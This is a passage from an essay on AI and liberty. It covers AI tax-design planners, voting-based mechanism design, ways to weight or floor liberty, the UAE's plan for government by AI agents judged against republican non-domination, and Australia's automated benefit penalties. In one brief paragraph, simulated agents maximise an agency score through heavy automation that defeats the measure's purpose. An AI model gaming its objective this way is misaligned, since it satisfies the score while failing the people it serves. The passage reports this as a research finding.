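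A pension engine on this model would ask Nora when she hopes to stop working and how she would cope if the market fell the year before, rather than label any plan Best. But questions can also steer her towards saving more ("What if you live to 95?") or spending ("What if you die at 66?"). Koralus accepts that a tutor's own views influence which questions she asks, and that a manipulator can look like a philosopher. His safeguards are strict privacy, users' ownership of their systems, and a market where users can choose between rival assistants and the sets of questions they use. Choosing well in that market would take some of the judgment that McCord fears people will lose, and nobody has yet tested the whole design.

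Koralus doesn't expect people to question everything, because that would paralyse them. He compares a good setting for quick decisions to a fridge stocked so carefully by its owner that whatever the owner grabs is something they would have chosen after thinking about it. A well-designed default works in much the same way, so Koralus is closer to Sunstein than his warnings of "soft totalitarianism" suggest. They differ mainly over who should design the setting. Sunstein would let a public body do it, provided people can go elsewhere, whereas Koralus wants people to keep control of it themselves.

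## AI systems that design taxes and redistribution

A tax system changes the payoffs of everyone's choices, whereas a choice engine advises one person at a time. Since 2020, researchers have trained AI systems to design tax systems. These AI systems search for the rules that give a simulated society the highest score on a social welfare function, without assessing what is good for any particular person.

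### Turning welfare into a score

One such function multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is everyone's total income. Equality is 1 if all have the same and 0 if one person has everything:

equality = 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini,

where N is the number of people and Gini is a standard index of inequality.

Suppose four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins after tax. Their total is 100 and equality is 0.67, so the score is 67. A higher tax might discourage some work and leave them with 15, 20, 25 and 30 coins, a total of 90. Equality rises to 0.81 and the score to 73, so a planner with this objective chooses the higher tax.

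The arithmetic is easy, but predicting how much people will earn under each tax is not. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived a formula for the best tax rate on the next coin earned at a given income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the weight the planner gives to people above that income, a depends on the shape of the income distribution, and e, the elasticity, measures how strongly earnings fall when the tax rate rises. If G is 0.2 and a is 1.5, increasing e from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers the resulting tax rate from 68 to 52 per cent.

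Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with trial and error. The software tries a tax, receives a score, and adjusts itself to choose high-scoring taxes more often.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) used this method in a simulated economy in *The AI Economist*, and revised the system in a second paper of the same name (2021). Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The most skilled earn up to three times as much per house as the least skilled. Each run lasts ten tax years. The planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of five, which allows about 1.8 billion tax schedules. The workers share the tax revenue equally.

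The workers and the planner learn together:

1. The workers practise without taxes until they can earn a living.
2. The planner sets almost random rates, so the workers learn to respond to many different taxes.
3. The planner starts to favour rates that raised its score.
4. The workers adapt to these rates, which changes the score the rates produce, so the planner adjusts again. This continues for up to a billion steps.

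The least skilled workers learned to gather and sell materials, and the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody had programmed these jobs.

Zheng and colleagues had the planner maximise either equality multiplied by productivity or workers' average utility, weighted so that someone with half the income counted twice as much. A worker's utility rose with her coins and fell with her labour. The team compared the results with a free market without taxes, rates adapted from the 2018 US federal income tax, and the Saez formula.

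In a simple economy that fits Saez's assumptions, the AI planner found almost the same tax rates as his formula. In the building economy with four workers, it beat the formula by more than 12 per cent on equality times productivity and by more than 8 per cent on income-weighted utility. With ten workers, the gains were 8.6 per cent and 2 per cent respectively. The free market always had the highest productivity and the lowest equality.

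Saez's formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder made her buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the poorest workers. The AI planner could learn about such effects from experience. It set its highest rates on middle incomes, with lower rates just above and below them. Zheng and colleagues say that such schedules can't be explained intuitively, which would be a serious problem for a taxpayer who wanted to challenge one.

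The 2020 version also tested a learned tax with human players, who played the game online for real money. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity and better on income-weighted utility.

The researchers said their results were not ready to become real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of taxes depends on the welfare function and on which responses the simulation includes. For example, Saez's formula always beat the US rates on income-weighted utility but often lost to them on equality times productivity. The simulated workers also could not emigrate, hide their income or vote the planner out.

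### Democratic AI

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a welfare function themselves, so they trained a system to find a rule for sharing money that people would vote for.

In the game, one player receives 10 coins a round and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player decides how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee shares it out. If the shares are equal, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin she puts in, so she earns the most by contributing nothing and taking her share of what the others put in.

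The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played earlier versions of the game. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. They tested this rule on new people, who tried two rules and voted for one.

| Rival | How it shares the fund | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66% |
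| Libertarian | By coins contributed | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | By the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 55% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | Mainly to poorer players, if incomes were unequal | 57% |
| Human referees | As they thought best | 63% |

The human referees had up to an hour of training and earned £2 for every vote. The AI's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, so a player who gave 2 coins out of 2 earned as much credit as one who gave 10 out of 10. But the rule returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It did worst against the liberal egalitarian rule when incomes were most unequal, winning 47 per cent of the votes, a difference that could be due to chance.

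### Systems since 2025

In a follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) dropped the votes and trained a planner to maximise the total money players kept. The planner handed out resources from a shared pool, and players chose how much to return. It produced about 150 per cent more than the best simple rule, which gave players resources in proportion to what they had last returned, and the money was more equally spread. The simple rule often shut players out for good, whereas the planner cut off players who returned too little but soon let them back in. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the planner and that they could explain to players, who liked it better.

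Other researchers replaced the AI Economist's workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to 100 workers with ages, jobs and opinions, and based their incomes on US census data. A language model acted as the planner, and the taxes it proposed achieved about 90 per cent of the highest attainable welfare. In one version, workers voted each year on whether to replace the planner, which raised welfare further. Karten and colleagues call designing such rules "the ultimate nudging problem", although taxes change what options cost and nudges hardly do. In *TaxAgent* (2025), another language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, ahead of Saez's formula.

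*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that infers people's hidden traits, such as skill, from their behaviour. In the AI Economist's simulation, it matched a standard planner's productivity and achieved more equality.

### Where liberty appears

Multiplying equality by productivity scores a tax only on the coins people earn. Two taxes that lead to the same incomes get the same score, even if one makes everybody work twice as long. Income-weighted utility subtracts a penalty for labour, so it values free time, but equally whether or not the worker chose it. In Karten and colleagues' simulation, some workers also lost utility when they disliked their taxes. This penalises the planner for taxes people resent, but not for controlling people who don't mind.

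In these systems, people's liberty depends mainly on which actions the planner can take. The AI Economist can't order anyone to build a house, and it must apply the same tax schedule to everyone. Its designers set these limits before training, so the planner can't break them even to raise welfare.

Designers can also let a planner infer each worker's skill and set individual tax rates. The planner could then tax people on what they are able to earn instead of what they earn, and a gifted builder who wanted to work less might be unable to afford to. Zheng and colleagues foresaw that richer data could make individual taxes possible and called for "robust debate" about them.

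### Does a majority vote remove paternalism?

Letting players vote answers one objection to paternalism, because no official decides what they ought to want. A rule against free riding also isn't paternalistic if people support it to protect themselves from others. But majorities can be paternalistic too. If three of four colleagues vote to ban burgers because burgers are bad for the fourth, he is no freer than if the agency running the canteen had banned them.

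A vote can remove paternalism for people who agree with the result, but it moves power over those who lose from the planner to the majority. The losers may be less dominated if they can contest the result.

Koster and colleagues' voting method gave voters in the minority a better chance of getting their choice than most elections do. Each rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equalled its share of the votes, so a lone dissenter in a group of four had a one in four chance of playing under the rule she preferred. However, players could choose only between two rules that the researchers had picked.

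The votes that trained the AI were also predictions, based on how much each simulated player received relative to her starting coins. If a real player would have rejected a generous rule because she found it intrusive, the training score would not have reflected it. After voting, the real players answered seven questions comparing the referees. Their answers about fairness and transparency helped to predict their votes, though less than their answer about their own earnings. Only their answer about which referee was more lenient did not help, but this is weak evidence about liberty because a lenient referee in this game lets free riders off.

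The rule trained on selfish players shows how a majority might treat a minority. When incomes were unequal, it paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. That player could at least withhold money, a protection that a minority with nothing to withhold would lack. Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a "tyranny of the majority" and note that designers could add hard or soft constraints to protect particular groups. They also reject "AI government", in which machines would make the final decisions.

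### Liberty as a weight and as a floor

A planner can treat liberty as a soft or a hard constraint. A soft constraint gives liberty a weight in the objective, so a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh it. A hard constraint rules out any policy that falls below a minimum level of liberty. Under Sen's theorem, a planner faces this same choice.

In an invented example, policy A scores 100 on welfare and 4 on liberty, while policy B scores 90 and 8. If the planner multiplies the liberty score by a weight and adds it to the welfare score, B wins only when the weight is above 2.5, because B's four extra points of liberty then outweigh its ten-point loss in welfare. If the planner instead requires a liberty score of at least 6, A is ruled out and the planner chooses B.

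| Policy | Welfare | Liberty | Score with a weight of 2 | Score with a weight of 3 | Reaches a floor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4 | 108 | 112 | No |
| B | 90 | 8 | 106 | 114 | Yes |
| A, improved | 120 | 4 | 128 | 132 | No |

Suppose better software raises A's welfare to 120. The weight must then exceed 7.5 for B to win, so a weight of 3, which protected liberty last year, is no longer enough. The floor does not change. This difference matters particularly for an optimiser, because it searches for policies with more welfare, and each one it finds can raise the weight needed to protect liberty.

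Choosing B to meet the liberty floor means giving up 10 points of welfare at first and 30 after A improves. A floor of 6 would also exclude a policy with liberty of 5.9, however much it improved welfare. Above the floor, the planner gives no weight to extra liberty, so it will tend to give people the least liberty allowed. For example, it would choose a policy with welfare of 91 and liberty of 6 over B. Designers can reduce this problem by combining a floor with a weight for liberty above it.

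Someone must also set the floor, and whoever sets it can lower it. The pressure to lower it grows with the forgone welfare. Choosing a weight takes just as much judgment, but a floor is easier to audit because the auditor only has to check whether a policy meets it. A floor seems better for protecting basic liberties, and a weight for limiting minor inconveniences such as an extra form.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, argue that a complete social ranking can't be achieved in practice and that society can give AI systems only a partial one. Almost anyone would prefer a policy that offers more welfare and more liberty. Two policies are harder to rank when one offers more welfare and the other more liberty, and putting a numerical weight on liberty hides the disagreement over which is better.

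### Putting agency into the objective

Another option is to multiply. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes a score for economies undergoing automation:

score = agency × well-being × economic stability.

The score is zero if any of the three components is zero. Kandasamy says this stops one component from compensating for another, but that is true only when a component is zero. In the example above, welfare times liberty is 400 for A and 720 for B, so A would score higher than B if its welfare rose above 180.

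In a simulation, Kandasamy trained software agents representing government, industry and the population, with the score on his measure of agency as their only reward. They settled on heavy automation and little redistribution, which scored well but defeated the purpose of the measure. He concludes that a minimum level of redistribution must be enforced separately. The measure also covers only employment, adequate wages and what happens to the hours that automation frees, so people who could not criticise their government might still receive the highest score.

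*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) builds autonomy into the standard theory of markets. In its model, each person's welfare depends on goods, rights and institutions. People can trade some rights at a price, while institutions assign or protect others. The test for whether a change would make someone better off and nobody worse off holds the protected rights fixed, so they act as floors. The model doesn't determine which rights deserve protection.

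Perrier also argues that people benefit less from satisfying a preference that someone else induced than from satisfying one they formed autonomously. On this view, a planner that nudged people into liking salad could not count their satisfaction with it at full value.

### Measuring liberty

Giving liberty a weight or a floor requires measuring it as a number, and the 4 and 8 in the example were made up. Counting options is the simplest method, but a canteen could double its menu by offering every salad with a second dressing, without giving diners much more liberty.

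Some AI researchers use a quantity called empowerment, which measures how far a person's actions determine what happens next. If the person can choose among n actions and each leads with certainty to a different outcome, their empowerment is log₂ n bits. A choice of four different dishes gives 2 bits, and a choice of eight gives 3. But whether the same salad with a new dressing counts as a different outcome depends on how the designers describe outcomes, so the measure doesn't solve the problem of how to count options that are nearly the same.

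*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead measures people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It does this without inferring their actual goals, because goals change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. This appeals to opponents of paternalism because the planner needs no theory of what is good for anyone. But people also use their freedom to give up options, for instance by marrying or taking vows, and a planner that rewarded open options might discourage such commitments.

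*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) extends this approach to whole populations, combining people's power into a fair total across individuals and over time. In most such totals, gains to others can still outweigh one person's loss, so each person would need a guaranteed minimum level of power. Someone whose many options depend on the planner's goodwill will also score well unless the measure includes the risk that the planner withdraws those options. A measure that omits this risk misses what matters most for freedom as non-domination.

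In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) reject measuring welfare on a single scale. They use the capability approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's lives by what they are really able to do and be. They argue that everyone has a claim to reach a threshold in each of several areas of life, so more money can't make up for having no say over one's own affairs. They state this mathematically, but say they don't currently intend anyone to turn it into code that checks compliance automatically.

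Their caution seems right for liberty as a whole. A public system could still measure parts of it, such as how long it takes to refuse a default or how many people get a decision changed on appeal, and set a minimum standard for each. These measures would leave out a good deal, but citizens could understand them and notice when a government failed to meet the standards.

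## The United Arab Emirates' plan for government by AI agents, and freedom as non-domination

Citizens who notice that their government has missed a standard also need some power to make it do better. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, people without that power are not free, however well their government treats them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to run half of its government on AI agents. The plan is a good test of the republican view because, if it works, it may serve people very well.

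### Half of the government in two years

The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced the plan on 23 April 2026. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through a series of steps with little or no supervision. It might check an application, request a missing document and then issue a permit. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, half of the government's sectors, services and operations will move to such agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will assess ministers partly on how quickly they make the change.

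By October the first agents were working on procurement, tax audits, customer satisfaction and technical support, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. The cabinet also has an AI adviser, which The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) describes as 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and laws and make recommendations to ministers.

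Most residents will deal with the agents through Mira, an assistant that the government plans to release in March 2027. They will tell Mira in everyday language what they need, and it will find the right service and complete the paperwork. Khaleej Times' *From passports to grades to doctor visits, Mira will handle it all* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a father planning a trip asked Mira to check his family's passports. Mira filed a renewal for one child's expired passport, renewed the father's identity card and issued a residency visa for the family's driver.

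Officials have given different impressions of how much Mira will do without being asked. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) reports that decisions will remain with the user and that Mira will make no payment without approval. But Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026) quotes the chief of government services as saying that Mira "applies on their behalf proactively".

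In October Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said officials had reviewed every government service and concluded that about 70 per cent could tolerate some use of AI. In the other 30 per cent, the risk of a mistake was too high. Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) also reports that no agent may make a decision that could affect a person's livelihood. Al Olama said this applied "especially at this point", while nobody knows what the technology can really do. Every agent must also connect to a "control tower", which logs its actions and reasoning so that people and other agents can audit them.

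The target seems to have softened. The strategy that the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" in half of the government's work, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). This wording could cover a clerk who uses an agent to prepare a file and then decides the case herself. A technology executive quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* thought that the government could reach 50 per cent if it counted such services, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas would remain difficult.

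### Ramos and Stojmenova Duh's objection

Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, Slovenia's former minister of digital transformation, called the plan "reckless" in the month it was announced. They point to automated systems that wrongly accused benefit claimants in the Netherlands and Australia, and to Arkansas and Idaho, where algorithms replaced nurses in assessing how much home care disabled people needed. Some people lost 20 to 50 per cent of their care overnight, and courts eventually stopped the systems.

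Their first worry is that an agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one person. They also doubt that anyone could trace a mistake through a long series of automated steps, since even the creators of the Arkansas system couldn't fully explain it. Finally, automation tends to make citizens prove that the software is wrong, when the state should have to justify its decision. Proving this is hardest for people who have little time or money or don't speak the language well.

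Ramos and Stojmenova Duh wrote before Al Olama announced the livelihood rule, which seems to exclude most of their examples. The control tower should also make mistakes easier to trace, although an agent's record of its reasoning may not show what caused a decision. Scale can also help, because correcting one agent can fix thousands of cases, whereas an office may have to retrain its caseworkers one by one.

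The effect of the livelihood rule depends heavily on how officials interpret it. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh imagine a migrant worker who can't renew his residency because an agent can't read his employer's documents. Residency permits will be among Mira's first services, and a foreign worker who loses his permit usually loses his job. If Mira only files the application and an official decides it, the government has kept to its rule. Tax audits are a harder case, because an audit can ruin a small business even if a human signs the final bill.

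Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also criticise the government for judging ministries by speed of adoption, which they call "a vendor's metric". Al Olama has since said that the government looks at whether AI improves people's quality of life. That is a better target, but a ministry with a two-year deadline may still put speed first.

Most of this criticism concerns bad results, so better software could resolve much of it. The republican objection would apply even if the agents never made a mistake.

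### The slave with a kind master

A slave whose kind master never gives him orders can work, eat and travel as he likes. Nobody interferes with him, so he has a good deal of negative liberty. But he lives this way only because his master allows it. If the master loses his temper, or dies and leaves him to a crueller heir, the slave can do nothing about it.

Republicans conclude that the slave is unfree. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to revive their view, calls his condition domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, uses Pettit's definition, by which one party dominates another to the extent that:

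1. it is able to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so "with impunity and at will";
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

The first condition requires only the ability to interfere, which the kind master has. The second is not met if the powerful party needs someone's permission to interfere, or would face consequences for interfering, such as losing a court case. The third allows for domination in only part of a person's life. An employer, for example, may dominate a worker's choice of hours but not his choice of religion.

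People can also suffer interference without domination. In another of Pettit's examples, a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells her to return it only if he gives a day's notice. When he asks for it at midnight and she refuses, she interferes with him, but on his own instructions.

| | Does someone interfere? | Does someone dominate him? |
|---|---|---|
| Slave with a cruel master | Yes | Yes |
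| Slave with a kind master | No | Yes |
| Drinker whose friend keeps the key | Yes | No |
| Man whose neighbours leave him alone and would face trial if they attacked him | No | No |

Governments can't avoid interfering, since they tax people and enforce laws. Pettit asks whether their power is arbitrary. In *Republicanism* (1997), he called power arbitrary unless something forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he put more weight on control, arguing that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share equally in controlling it, both by voting and by being able to contest particular decisions. A citizen who loses a fair vote still has to obey a law she dislikes, but she can regard this as bad luck rather than as the will of a master.

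Software that optimises welfare constantly takes account of people's interests, or at least those it measures. Pettit's earlier test also requires that something force the people in charge to make sure it continues to do so. His later test requires that the people whose welfare is being optimised be able to force them to do this.

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Its voters elect half of a council that can advise the government but not replace it, and most residents are foreigners who have no vote. By Pettit's standard, the government dominated its residents long before it had AI, so the question is whether the agents will reduce or worsen that domination.

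### Why good results don't answer the objection

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, describe a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, so she votes just as a free woman would, and counting her votes would never reveal that she is unfree. Pettit says a person is free only if interference is "robustly" absent, meaning it would stay absent even if other people became less friendly.

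Dependence can also change how people behave. The slave may flatter his master to keep him kind, and Pettit gives the similar example of someone who praises a bad-tempered spouse to avoid an outburst. A resident who relies on the government for her visa and her children's school places might likewise decide not to complain about a minister, although nobody has threatened her. A satisfaction survey would probably miss this, because even a slave could be satisfied with a kind master. The UAE reports 92 per cent satisfaction with its priority services, which is a real achievement but does not measure how far residents depend on the government's goodwill.

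At Mira's launch, the minister of cabinet affairs recalled that Sheikh Mohammed had once ordered the removal of officials' office doors to bring them closer to the public. Pettit uses a similar image when he says that freedom requires not only open doors but also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no penalty. A ruler who can have the doors removed is such a doorkeeper, because he can also have them put back.

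The philosopher Seth Lazar doesn't accept Pettit's theory, but he agrees that good results are not enough. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he argues that anyone who governs others must answer three questions: what they use their power for, how they use it, and who gave them the right to it. His example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. The board often decides well and follows careful procedures, but it has no authority to govern Facebook's users because the company created it unilaterally. He makes an exception for grave emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent a disaster.

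He also imagines a virtual city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes it impossible to break the rules. Nobody there can hit anyone or steal, so the designers never need to threaten or punish people. One can still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules, and the same question applies to an agent that carries out a policy perfectly.

Someone who needs a visa by Friday may reasonably care more about getting it than about who controls the system. Republican theorists can accept this. Rubel and colleagues treat unfreedom as a harm that other goods, such as public health, can sometimes outweigh. On this view, fast and accurate services may be worth some loss of freedom, but that loss still counts as a harm.

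### Replacing the official at the counter

Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that software can reduce domination. According to Hamilton, they give three reasons: an algorithm has no will of its own, so it can't be a master; it applies rules without leaving officials any discretion; and moods, hunger and pride don't influence it as they do human judgment.

This is a strong argument for anyone who has depended on a bad-tempered official. Suppose a foreign worker called Joseph needs a stamp from a clerk who dislikes his accent. The clerk can lose his form or send him away for another document, so Joseph will be very polite to him. An agent that handled the application at any hour, in Joseph's own language, would free him from depending on the clerk. The control tower would also log the agent's actions, while clerks rarely record the reasons for their delays.

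Sparks and Jayaram's conditions are that the people's representatives introduce the software and that citizens can contest its decisions by appealing to a person or another automated system. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, for instance, customers must have enough influence over the bank to ensure that the algorithm doesn't simply carry out its creators' will.

Their second reason applies better to older software than to AI agents. A program that follows fixed rules treats identical applications identically, but an agent built on a language model has to interpret its instructions, and may do so differently from case to case. Lazar observes that the principles companies give their models overlap and conflict, so the models do much of the work of applying them without human input. Some of the clerk's discretion therefore passes to the agent.

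The rest passes to whoever instructs the agent. A government with 500 clerks can't control all of them closely. Some clerks abuse this freedom, but others use it to overlook a missing document or delay a cruel order. With agents, whoever gives the instructions can change every decision at once. Lazar says that algorithmic power can reach as many people as a law while adapting to each of them. He adds that a single leader can alter it without anyone else's cooperation, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he changed what Facebook showed its users.

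Automation can therefore free Joseph from the clerk's power but give the minister more power over him. This may well be a good exchange in a country where voters can remove the minister and courts can overrule her. It is more doubtful in the UAE, where Joseph can't vote and the cabinet can change the agents' instructions. Sparks and Jayaram's own conditions support this conclusion.

### Software, supplier or state

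Under Pettit's definition, software probably can't dominate anyone, because interference has to be more or less intentional. Hamilton's example is a passenger who unknowingly takes someone else's favourite seat on the train, which spoils the other person's plans but does them no injustice. A flood can destroy a house without dominating its owner, and an AI agent with no intentions wouldn't dominate anyone either.

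Lazar, however, says that an AI system itself exercises power when its decisions materially affect people in ways that its designers and operators can't foresee or control. He doesn't mean that the system is morally responsible. The more agents fit this description, the harder it becomes to find someone who decided to refuse Joseph's permit. But a person or institution did decide to use the agent and can switch it off, and so can still dominate Joseph.

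Officials at the October meeting where Al Olama spoke took a similar view of responsibility. According to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026), Gabon's digital minister said the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to a citizen. Gulf News attributes the remark to Al Olama, who, unlike Gabon's minister, could have been describing the UAE's policy.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, argues that the developers and deployers of AI systems together dominate the people those systems affect, in fields such as healthcare and public administration. She gives three reasons. Developers and deployers make the important decisions. Many AI systems work in ways nobody can fully explain, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. Existing social structures also strengthen the decision-makers and weaken others' ability to challenge them. Maas concludes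 that making systems easier to explain or voluntarily consulting users isn't enough without legal and economic change.

A system that rated American schoolteachers illustrates all three reasons. Rubel and colleagues report that its results were fragile and impossible to reproduce, and that it came with no specific explanation of its method. If the teachers had understood the system, they could have warned future employers about its faults or campaigned against it. Instead, they had to go to court. Rubel and colleagues count this as domination to the extent that individuals can't afford to sue.

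They reach a different judgment about Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced after seeing a secret score of his risk of reoffending, partly because he would probably have received the same sentence without it. That is a weak reason by Pettit's standard, because the woman whose husband lets her vote also gets the same result as a free woman. It matters more whether Loomis could effectively challenge the score.

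Hamilton is mainly concerned with technology companies. He argues that users of social media and online services have little control over the algorithms that influence them, and that they cannot realistically leave, because avoiding a company like Google would mean giving up most of the internet. A government is even harder to avoid, because only it can issue its residency permits.

Companies could also gain power over the UAE government. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partners have joined the platform on which ministries will build their agents. *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches partnerships* (WAM, 2026) lists Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services among nine companies that will train federal staff. A supplier that withdrew or changed its model could disrupt many services at once. The government wants to keep at least 90 per cent of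 its agents on secure government infrastructure. This should reduce the risk, but residents gain little control when power moves from a supplier to the state.

In Mira's demonstration, the driver got his residency visa through a conversation between his employer and the government. Domestic workers in the UAE generally depend on an employer to sponsor their residency, so the employer has the same power over the driver whether a clerk or an AI agent issues the visa. Faster software makes getting the visa more convenient, mainly for the employer. The driver would be less dominated if he could change jobs without risking his right to stay.

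### Does only the probability matter?

Philosophers such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that republicans exaggerate the importance of unused power. On their view, people's freedom depends on how likely others are to stop them from acting. If the kind master is almost certain never to interfere, his slave has nearly as much freedom as anyone else. If the master will stay kind only while the slave flatters him, the slave can't both insult him and go where he likes. The slave then has fewer combinations of actions available, and so less negative liberty. Carter and Kramer therefore see no need for a separate idea of non-domination.

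This view still gives people good reason to worry about unchecked power. In an invented example, a ministry that nobody can challenge has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning against Joseph's community. He is fairly safe in any one year, but over twenty years the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 per cent.

If courts would block nine out of ten such attempts, the yearly risk falls to 0.2 per cent and the risk over twenty years to about 4 per cent. Even someone who cares only about probability should therefore want the courts. But nobody can measure the yearly risk reliably, because an agent's error rate in a trial cannot be used to predict what a future cabinet will tell it to do.

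The two sides still disagree about a master who is certain to remain kind. Republicans consider his slave unfree. Carter and Kramer can agree that slavery wrongs the slave, because it denies him equal status, without counting that wrong as a loss of freedom. Their explanation seems at least as natural as Pettit's, though few real masters are certain to remain kind.

Lazar also favours probability, and rejects the republican ideal for two reasons. The first is that eliminating the possibility of domination is neither achievable nor desirable. A dozen neighbours could overpower almost anyone if they agreed to, and a police force strong enough to stop them could overpower that person too. Removing every such possibility would also remove much that people value, since parents, surgeons and close friends all have some power to do harm.

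Pettit can reply that neighbours who have made no plan do not yet have a shared will, and so are not yet a master. His definition also allows for degrees of domination, so a society can reduce domination without eliminating it, by making interference harder or riskier. This answers much of Lazar's first objection, but it brings Pettit's view closer to his critics', because interference that is harder or riskier is usually also less likely.

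Lazar's second reason is that "domination" combines several different complaints. He prefers to ask separately about liberty, which he understands as protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, about equality between people, and about collective self-determination, meaning a community's power to shape the terms on which its members live together. Applied to the UAE's plan, these values lead to different questions and remedies:

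| Value | Question about the agents | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty | How likely are they to interfere wrongly with someone? | Audits, accurate software, limits on risky uses |
| Equality | Can residents hold officials to account? | Access to the logs, appeals to an independent body |
| Collective self-determination | Who decides what the agents are for? | A legislature that residents elect and that can change the plan |

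The control tower and the livelihood rule mainly protect liberty. They could make the agents much safer without giving residents any more say. Better appeals would improve equality, and the government could introduce them without holding elections. Self-determination would require a change in the political system, which better software could not provide.

Lazar's approach shows more clearly than Pettit's what each reform would achieve, because it separates the three values. Pettit's theory explains why the complaints so often occur together, since people who can't control those in power tend to be at risk, unequal and without a say. In practice, the two approaches recommend much the same reforms. Al Olama's control tower already keeps a record of each agent's actions for the government's own auditors. Both Pettit and Lazar would count it as an improvement if Joseph could see the record of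 his own case and take it to a tribunal independent of the cabinet, even if the agent had decided his case correctly.

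## Automated penalties for job seekers in Australia

When a parliament gives people legal protection against automated decisions, the protection has no effect until officials build it into their software and procedures. In 2022 the Australian Parliament passed such a protection for unemployed people at risk of losing their benefits, but for more than two years afterwards, software continued to cancel payments without applying it.

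The software runs the Targeted Compliance Framework, which the Australian government introduced in 2018 to make job seekers look for work. It applies fixed rules and doesn't learn from results, so it is much simpler than an AI planner. Its early steps put only a little pressure on claimants, but they add up to a penalty that can leave them without money for food.

### From the first demerit to cancellation

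People on unemployment benefit have to agree to a Job Plan, apply for a minimum number of jobs, attend appointments and interviews, and accept suitable work. The government calls these tasks mutual obligations. Most claimants have a provider, a company or charity that sets their tasks under a government contract and decides whether they had a valid reason for missing one. Services Australia, a federal agency, pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the whole scheme.

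Suppose a man called Dean lives with his partner and gets A$715.10 a fortnight. He reads badly and often misunderstands messages about his appointments. The table shows what happens to him at each stage described in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

| Dean's failures without an accepted reason | Result | Benefit lost |
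|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | A demerit point each | None |
| 3rd | Third demerit, then a capability interview with his provider | None |
| 4th | Fourth demerit | None |
| 5th | Fifth demerit, then a capability assessment by Services Australia | None |
| 6th | First penalty | One week, about $358 |
| 7th | Second penalty | Two weeks, about $715 |
| 8th | Cancellation, with a four-week wait before payments can resume | Four weeks, about $1,430 |

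The two capability checks are meant to identify people who can't do the tasks they are set. If either finds that Dean can't meet his requirements, he returns to the start. But he is ashamed of how poorly he reads and tells nobody, so he passes both. By the eighth failure he has lost about $2,500, or seven weeks' income. He must then apply again, and he restarts at the first penalty, not the first demerit. He needs three months without a failure to leave the penalty stage.

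The first five failures bring no financial penalty, but the provider can suspend Dean's payment after a missed task until he gets back in touch. If he takes longer than four weeks, he can lose the payment altogether, no matter how few demerits he has.

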